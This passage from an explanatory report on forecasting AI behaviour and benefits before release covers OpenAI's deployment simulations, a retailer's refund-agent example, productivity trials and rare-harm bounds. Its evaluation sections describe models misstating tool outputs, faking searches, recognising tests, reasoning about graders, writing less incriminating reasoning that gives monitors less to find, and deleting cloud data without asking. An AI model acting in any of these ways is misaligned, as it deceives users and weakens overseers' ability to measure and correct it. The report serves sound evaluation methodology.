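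Before a launch, an evaluator knows only that the simulation predicts a large change in a rate, and has to decide whether to believe it. Going by the published rates, which are rounded, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases. The rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those 12, but by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 7. A large predicted change is a good reason to investigate, though it will sometimes be a false alarm.

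### Predicting how often something will happen

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's output | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
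| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but its rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for the public, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all releases. A behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others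 and any forecast that distinguishes common behaviours from rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that copies GPT-5.2's rates.

The registered comparison with unchanged rates used a stricter score. If p is the forecast rate and q is the actual rate, the score is

−[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

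Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is p = q. The simulation was closer than the unchanged rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation forecasts better than assuming that nothing will change.

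A few common behaviours largely determine the average. The simulation would have come out slightly ahead without its poor forecast for untrue facts, and much further behind without its good forecast for tool outputs. It did better than the challenging prompts on 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmation.

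The simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the other 9. When a rate has changed little, the simulation's errors are larger than the change. A company that already runs an agent and is considering a new version should probably start from the error rates it has measured and depart from them only if a replay shows a big difference. The retailer has no earlier agent, so its alternative to a replay is the vendor's reweighted score.

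### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people's conversations have changed since the recordings. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. Any gap between that rate and the real one must come from the environment (or from chance), because the model and the conversations are the same. The gap between replaying GPT-5.4's conversations and replaying GPT-5.2's must come from the conversations. The two ratios multiply:

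r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The retailer can do the same calculation after launch. Suppose a replay of last year's requests predicts 300 wrong payments a month, but the agent makes 450 in its first month. The retailer then replays that month's requests and gets 360. The change in customers' requests accounts for a factor of 1.2 (360 ÷ 300), and differences between the replay and the real system account for 1.25 (450 ÷ 360). These two effects can also cancel out, so an accurate total doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

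For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its simulation but can't control what users write.

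Changes in the conversations mattered less, but the conversations did change over time. Rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to its instructions during those weeks may explain part of the variation. The researchers sampled from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better. A retailer forecasting for January, when many gifts are returned, should replay requests from last January as well as from last month.

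Neither ratio reveals mistakes by the grader. If the grader misses half the invented facts before and after release, the forecast can match the rate measured after release even though both are half the true rate. The retailer therefore needs a person to check a sample of the grades.

OpenAI has kept using the method. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI called the simulation experimental and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases. By July, in the card for GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported a median environment error of 1.2 times for harmful content and 1.5 times for dishonest and similar behaviour. The company now also compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's, so that errors common to both cancel out.

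But OpenAI also reports in the July card that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had changed too much since it made them. This happened even though it had, in principle, frozen the graders. The retailer can avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the whole replay setup until it has checked the forecast, even if it builds a better setup before then.

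### Finding misbehaviour that nobody listed

Counting helps only with behaviours that someone has thought to look for. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and according to Williams and colleagues it was the only significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT over the period. Their automated auditor would have found it before release. They ran this check after release, when they already knew about the behaviour, and they call it limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common failure.

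For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and the audit of real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the auditor notices every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The team didn't test that assumption, and the auditor could easily miss a behaviour that looks normal to it.

### Whether the model notices the test

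Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, could make all of these forecasts misleading. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from real use or a test. They also used one monitor to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another to search for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or supervise it.

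| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The traditional tests included SWE-bench, mathematics problems and scenarios that tempt a model to cheat. The model seems to have recognised them mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Some people use ChatGPT for homework or to try out its abilities, which explains much of the 5.4% in real use. A model could recognise a refund test in similar ways, for example if every customer wrote in complete sentences and asked about order number 12345.

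This is the method's best result, because the gap between 5% and 99% is too large for any plausible measurement error to explain. It shows that the model can't easily tell replayed conversations from real ones. It doesn't prove that the model behaves identically in both, and the small remaining difference may come from tools. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test, and that these are more common in real use than in a simulation without simulated tools.

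The two measures that rely on written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to write anything incriminating. A low count for such a model could mean that it rarely suspects a test or that it rarely writes down its suspicions.

### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying a chat requires only text, but an agent also uses tools to act on the world. An unreleased coding agent with access to real systems might delete files or leak data during the test, causing the harm the evaluator wanted to predict. Without working tools, the agent won't behave as it would in real use.

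Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the result that the real tool would probably have returned. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that it can repeat a result if the agent issues the same command
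- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where it can run commands
- a database of past commands and the results they produced
- read-only access to network services

To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

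A simulated tool result can look realistic and still be wrong. "The parcel arrived on Tuesday" and "the parcel has not arrived" look equally realistic, but only one justifies a refund. A better check is whether the agent misbehaves as often with simulated tools as with real ones. OpenAI says the difference between the two rates for GPT-5.4 was just within the margin of error. Realism ratings also depend on the judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol was both the agent and the judge, it picked the simulated version as more realistic only 42% of the time.

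According to OpenAI's July card, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The forecast seems to have been right, since OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model, although rates stayed low. Some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of the model, so the forecast didn't rely only on older data.

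A simulation with more than 54,000 Codex tasks produced about half as many serious flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests, so much of the improvement is probably real, but some of the difference might arise because Astra's reasoning gives the monitor less to find.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI invented this method, supplied the conversations, wrote the graders and judged the results. It also has a commercial interest in seeming able to predict what its models will do. In its favour, the team registered its hypotheses, published the one that failed, and corrected a transcription error that had made the simulation look better. But nobody outside OpenAI seems to have replicated the study, and detailed criticism is hard to find. One press report, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, repeats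 the company's figures and quotes no outside researcher.

An exact replication would require ChatGPT's private conversations. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to older models in exchange for sharing their chats. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

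Outsiders also can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a more serious weakness. For the six behaviours most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Replaying old chats is therefore a reasonable way to study a chatbot but a poor way to study an agent, such as one that handles refunds.

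They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of these models also appeared in a comparison based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models had a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising, because Petri targets serious misbehaviour and WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mainly reflect general quality. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. An older OpenAI judge gave almost the same ranking, but it could have the same bias.

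### A replay with the retailer's own requests

The retailer can use the same method on a small scale. Its archive is a better source than WildChat because it contains the same kind of requests that the agent will receive. The retailer could choose 2,000 of last quarter's 30,000 requests at random, without excluding tedious or confusing ones, and have the vendor's agent answer them.

Tools are easier to simulate here than in programming, because a refund agent needs only a few. A fake payment tool can record the amount and reply "paid". The order database is harder to simulate because today's records show how each old case ended, so an agent that looks up an order might find the refund already there. The retailer has to restore each record to its state when the email arrived, including the warehouse's two-day delay. It should also check that it is allowed to use customers' messages this way,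 and replace names and card numbers consistently across the emails and the database.

Somebody then has to write down the right decision for each request without seeing the agent's answer. They can start from the staff's original decisions, but these include mistakes and unofficial exceptions to the 30-day limit. Reviewing 2,000 requests at one minute each takes 33 hours. The computing would cost $220 to $1,420 if each request cost between $0.11 and $0.71, as in the cheaper and more expensive computer-work tests. The staff time may well cost more.

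Suppose the agent makes a wrong payment in 60 of the 2,000 cases, or 3%. The forecast is then 300 wrong payments a month, with a range of roughly 225 to 375 from chance alone. The retailer records this forecast before launch and applies the same scoring afterwards. It should also read a few hundred of the replies in full, because OpenAI's list won't include some failures of a refund agent, such as promising a refund date that the bank can't meet.

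The first email in each case is the best one to replay, because the customer wrote it before anyone replied. Later emails respond to what staff said. For example, if a staff member asked for a photograph but the agent would have refused the claim outright, the customer would never have sent the agent that photograph. This problem is smaller for OpenAI, which replaces one chatbot with a similar one, than for a retailer that replaces people with software.

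### New uses, new permissions and rare harms

The same dependence on recordings limits what any replay can predict. A shop that opens in another country has no past requests from there. If the retailer raises the agent's payment limit from $50 to $500, it can give the replayed agent a fake tool with the higher limit, but the archive won't include requests from people who would start sending false claims once they heard about the change. A recorded customer also can't reword a request after the replayed agent refuses it. Williams and colleagues tested similar chatbots in succession, and warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

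Longer tasks raise the same concern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed this behaviour.

Replaying past conversations can miss rare harms. OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and the retailer can only measure much more common ones. A replay of 2,000 requests has a 14% chance of missing a failure that affects one request in 1,000. The leak of payment details, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each month, would occur about once in 10 million requests. Even if the retailer replayed a full year of 120,000 requests, it would have only a 1.2% chance of seeing that leak.

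Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the skewed sample. Irregular requests make up 5% of the retailer's requests, so a random sample of 2,000 would include about 100. The retailer could instead replay 1,000 irregular requests and 1,000 others, then weight the two failure rates by 5% and 95% to estimate the overall rate. This tests ten times as many irregular requests with the same number of replays. The method helps only if the retailer can tell which old requests are likely to cause trouble, and it can't reveal a harm that none of them would trigger.

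## Estimating benefits before committing to a system

A replay estimates how often the agent would make a wrong payment, but not how much it would save. Suppose a staff member takes 10 minutes on average to handle a refund request, from opening the email to closing the case, and costs the retailer $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute. An agent that handled the request alone would save $5.00 of staff time. One that wrote a draft for staff to check might cut the 10 minutes to 6 and save $2.00. These are the gains in the earlier table of net benefits. For 10,000 drafts a month, the saving would be $20,000 before the vendor's charges.

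That figure compares the agent with staff working as they do now, which may be the wrong comparison. The benefit depends on what would have happened without the system, which researchers call the counterfactual. Without the agent, the retailer might have added a web form that asks for the order number and a photograph. If the form alone cut the average time to 8 minutes, the agent would save only 2 minutes more, or $10,000 a month. Comparing this month with last month has a similar problem, because requests after Christmas may be easier or harder than those before it.

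A vendor's test score is also several steps away from a saving. The score measures how well the model does on a set of tasks. For that to lead to a saving, a person has to work well with the model, their team has to produce more, and the organisation has to gain something from the extra output. Some of the benefit can be lost at each step. People may leave out facts the model needs, or ignore its good advice. Faster work may pile up waiting for approval. Even if everything speeds up, the retailer may have no use for the 667 hours a month its staff save. If they spend those hours waiting for more emails, customers get quicker replies but the wage bill stays the same.

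### From a model's score to a person's performance

The first loss can be very large. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK were given descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden and severe headache in a 20-year-old student. Each person had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

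When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the models' users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

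In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people hadn't described all their symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. People then had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

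The usual cheap tests, medical exam questions and simulated patients, didn't predict this. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

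The participants were acting out symptoms they didn't have. Real patients might describe their own more fully, which could explain part of the gap between the models alone and the people using them. But the acting can't easily explain why the control group did better at naming conditions, since its members were acting too. The age of the data is a more serious limitation. They come from August to October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would close the gap with real users or widen it.

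The retailer's customers also leave out information, and the simulated customers a vendor uses to test its agent may not do so in the same way. A trial with real people gives more reliable evidence. Researchers use similar trials to find out how much a model helps people who want to cause harm.

### Expected and measured time savings

Asking people whether a tool makes them faster is much easier than running a trial, but their answers can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known example, a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. As a measurement of AI, it is now mostly of historical interest. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without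 AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task.

In a trial by Becker and colleagues, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues found some evidence for several causes of the slowdown, including the programmers' familiarity with their projects and the tools' unreliability. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

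The 19% applies to a small group of experts using tools that developers have since replaced. The finding that the experts misjudged their own speed will probably stay relevant longer, because it did not depend on a particular model. The retailer's staff might similarly enjoy using the agent and conclude that it saves them time.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that this time AI changed the original programmers' time by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) and the new programmers' time by −4% (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time.

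METR doesn't trust these figures much, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that mattered most. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Programmers also found it hard to report their time when they ran several agents at once. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the trial measured, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

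This kind of selection is easy to recreate by accident. If the retailer lets staff choose which requests go into its trial, they may leave out the tedious ones that the agent would handle fastest.

### From one person's speed to a team's output

Even when an AI system saves one person time, it can create work for another. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review) per engineer within a year.

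The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of the rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The company didn't assign AI tools at random, and two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue plausibly that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

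Meanwhile, reviewers fell behind. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the tool's cost per pull request increased more than tenfold.

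It is hard to say how much this hurt the company. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and the extra pull requests weren't simply old ones split into smaller pieces. But defects in code can take a long time to appear, and He and colleagues say their checks don't show the value of the added code. The company measured success by the number of pull requests, which would have looked just as good if nobody had reviewed anything.

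The retailer could have the same problem if one supervisor has to approve every exception to the returns policy. Suppose the supervisor has time for 50 exceptions a day and staff with drafts start sending 80. The queue would grow by 30 customers a day, even though every member of staff works faster.

### From output to value

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra work becomes a finished product. They matched more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools to similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool, from code autocompletion to agents that work alone.

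| What developers produced | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects they worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating AI's output and human effort as ingredients that can't easily replace each other. They use a standard economic formula, which in its simplest form with two equally important ingredients is

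Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is the finished output, X is the work coming from the previous stage, H is the human effort required, and σ measures how easily X and H can replace each other. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by only 21%, and no further increase in X can bring the rise above 26%. These figures give X and H equal weights for illustration, but with H fixed, Y has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. A customer may therefore gain very little more from a tool that makes drafting ten times faster than from one that makes it twice as fast.

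More software doesn't necessarily mean people use more of it. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The new apps might be worse, or people might need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Since nobody assigned the AI tools at random, developers may have adopted them just before a busy period, though the researchers found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption.

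The number of refund requests that staff close is more like commits than releases. The retailer wants a customer who has the right amount of money, doesn't write again and keeps shopping there.

### Field trials in online shops

Some trials do find gains in final outcomes such as sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of users and products on an international shopping platform. AI increased sales in most of the uses tested, by up to 16.3%. According to Columbia Business School, the experiments covered seven uses, including search, chatbots and product descriptions, and the effects were strongest in customer service and search. The platform kept prices and staffing fixed, so changes in these can't explain the higher sales.

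This is good evidence that AI can create value for a retailer, even with the models of 2023 and 2024, though in some uses the effect was too small to detect. Fang and colleagues attribute the differences to how much the AI added to what the platform already did. The retailer therefore has to decide what would happen without the AI before it applies anyone else's percentage to its own business.

Wu, Fang and colleagues, in *When AI Decides*, tested AI-generated refund offers in an experiment with nearly a million customers. Some customers were offered a partial refund without having to return the item, while the rest had to send it back for a full refund. The AI offers increased payouts, but they lowered processing costs and led customers to buy more afterwards. Profit rose overall, even though some customers showed signs of exploiting the system. A trial that counted only payouts would have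 reached the opposite conclusion. However, the experiment changed the refund policy along with the technology, so some of the gain may come from letting customers keep the item, which staff could also have offered.

Two experiments at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform, had more mixed results. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some customer service staff an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Staff became faster and customers rated them higher, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Weaker staff gained the most. For the best fifth of staff, ratings fell and more customers came back, apparently because the assistant disrupted how these staff handled several chats at once.

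Staff could ignore the assistant, so Ni and colleagues estimated the effect of having access to it separately from the effect of using it. Suppose access to drafts saves the retailer's staff an average of 1 minute per request, but they use the drafts for only half of the requests. If access saves no time on the other half, each draft they use saves an average of 2 minutes. The retailer should use the 1-minute figure to decide whether to buy, because it would be paying for access.

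In August 2024, Taobao tried an agent that talked to customers directly while staff supervised. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes the trial, in which 302 workers supervised the agent and 345 worked without it for 17 days. Service became faster but no better overall. Staff could usually rescue a chat that was too difficult for the agent, but often failed when the customer was already frustrated. The supervising workers also became slightly faster, and got better ratings, in chats they handled without the agent. A comparison of only the agent's chats would have missed that benefit.

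### Designing a small trial

Before it buys anything, the retailer can run a trial of the agent's drafts on old requests. It draws requests at random from last quarter, restores the order records as it did for the replay, and has staff handle the requests in a copy of the system that sends no emails and pays out no money. It gives each request to someone who hasn't seen it before and chooses at random whether that person gets the agent's draft.

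The retailer writes down the main outcome before the trial starts. A sensible choice would be minutes of staff time per correctly closed request, including any time spent repairing a wrong decision on that request. If the retailer instead compared 20 unrelated outcomes afterwards and the agent had no effect on any of them, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, publicly registered their plan before collecting data. In their experiments, hired students play customers whose demands are written on cards, and either people or AI agents serve them. The retailer could also hire people to play customers, to see how the agent copes with real people's replies.

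The measured time has to include waiting for the agent, reading the draft, checking it against the order and correcting it. Otherwise, the trial counts the typing that the agent saves but not the checking that it adds. Staff who approved a draft every minute without reading it would seem to save 9 minutes per request, so the retailer should report the share of errors that staff catch alongside the measured time.

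The number of requests depends on how much handling times vary and on the smallest saving that would justify the purchase. For an 80% chance of detecting a real saving of δ minutes, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

Here, s is the standard deviation of handling times. If s is 6 minutes and the retailer wants to detect a saving of 2 minutes, it needs 142 requests in each group. Detecting a saving of 1 minute would take four times as many. The smaller trial, with 284 requests in total, would take about 40 hours of staff time, or $1,200. If the measured saving were 3 minutes, the 95% interval would run from about 1.6 to 4.4 minutes, or $8,000 to $22,000 a month.

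Becker and colleagues reduced the noise with little extra work by adjusting for programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take. The programmers misjudged how AI would affect their speed, but they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. If someone at the retailer can predict handling times as well as that before the random assignment, and the analysis adjusts for the predictions, 91 requests per group are enough.

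The retailer can learn little about accuracy from a trial of this size. To detect a rise in wrong decisions from 3% to 5%, it would need about 1,500 requests in each group and about 450 hours of staff time. It takes less staff time to estimate the agent's errors by replaying old requests and the reviewers' catch rate by planting mistakes.

The retailer also has to choose whether to randomise requests or people. If it randomises requests, each person works both with and without drafts, so differences between fast and slow staff mostly cancel out. However, staff may reuse phrases from the drafts on requests without them, which makes the agent's effect look smaller. Randomising people avoids this and can capture effects on their other work, as at Taobao, but it takes far more data. If a tenth of the variation in handling times comes from differences between people, 284 requests from ten people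 give only as much information as 76 independent ones. With ten staff, the retailer should probably randomise requests.

The retailer can learn whether customers write back or shop there again only through a limited release to real customers, because a trial on old requests cannot measure either.

### How quickly results go out of date

Research on benefits is slower than the release of new models. Bean and colleagues published their results more than a year after collecting the data. Tuck School of Business dates the experiment with Taobao's assistant to early 2024, and Ni and colleagues were still revising their paper in July 2026. METR first estimated that AI made its original programmers 19% slower, then about a year later that it made them 18% faster, although chance and selection may account for part of the change.

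The early links in the chain seem to change fastest. Demirer and colleagues estimate that code autocompletion increased commits by about 40% and releases by 10%, and that adding newer agent tools brought those increases to 180% and 30%. A two-year-old trial may therefore still be a fair guide to how much a slow approval step limits the gain, even though it no longer shows how well a current model drafts.

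The benefits of a system can also change as people gain experience with it. He and colleagues estimate that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached about twice its earlier level after nine months. Better models were released during those months, and the researchers couldn't separate their effect from that of practice. A two-week trial could therefore understate what the retailer's staff would eventually save. It could also overstate the savings, because staff who know they are being timed may work differently than they would in their fourth month of using the system. The baseline for comparison would also change if staff started pasting customers' emails into a chatbot on their own.

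The retailer should record the model version, instructions and date with every result, and keep the 284 requests. When the vendor changes the model, the retailer can have the new version draft replies to the same requests and compare them with the old drafts, all in a day. If the new drafts are noticeably longer, or wrong more often, it can repeat the staff trial for another $1,200. After launch, it could withhold drafts from a random 5% of requests, which would mean $1,000 a month in lost savings at $2.00 per request. METR's experience suggests arranging this at the start, before staff get used to the agent and no longer want to work without it.

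## Bounding rare and severe harms

A trial with 284 requests can measure a saving of two minutes, but it will probably miss an error that happens once in several thousand requests. Suppose the vendor's larger test, with 3,000 runs, produced no severe errors, such as sending one customer's bank details to another. That result would limit how often such errors can plausibly happen, though it wouldn't prove that the agent never makes them.

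### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent makes a severe error with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of getting through n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

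p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a severe error put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 1 in 1,000. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a month could therefore still make about 10 severe errors a month. The true rate may be much lower. But if 20 vendors each sold an agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about one of them would see no severe errors in 3,000 runs and could advertise that result.

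If one of the 3,000 runs had ended in a severe error, the bound would be about 4.7/n, or 16 severe errors a month. If the vendor then fixed that error, it would have to test the repaired agent on new requests rather than count the other 2,999 runs as a clean test.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The retailer should ask the vendor similar questions. If the vendor's checks catch only half of severe errors, the bound doubles to 20 a month. If the 3,000 runs were 600 requests run five times each, and the agent tends to fail on the same requests every time, the test provides little more information than 600 independent runs would, and the bound rises to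 close to 50 a month.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, points out that the rule also works for subgroups. The vendor's test included 300 disputed requests, so the bound for those is 1 in 100. The retailer receives 1,500 disputed requests a month, so the bound allows up to 15 severe errors among them. That is more than the 10 allowed by the overall figure, because disputes make up a larger share of the retailer's requests than of the vendor's test. For the tenth of the retailer's requests that the vendor never tested, n is zero and there is no bound. The agent could make a severe error on all 1,000 of them every month, and the vendor's test would still have found no severe errors.

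For the rarest harms, a test would need too many runs to be practical. The leak of payment details would happen about once in 10 million requests. To show that it is no more common than that, the retailer would need 30 million runs without a leak, which is as many requests as it receives in 250 years. At $0.11 per run, the test would cost $3.3 million, more than the $3 million a leak would cost.

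### Test-driving as proof of safety

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, made the classic version of this calculation for the research organisation RAND. They asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If R is the chance of getting through a mile without a death and C is the desired confidence, the number of miles is

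n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate up to about 200 times that of human drivers.

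Measuring the death rate takes even longer than bounding it. To estimate it to within 20%, a tester would need to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)². If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need more miles because deaths would be rarer.

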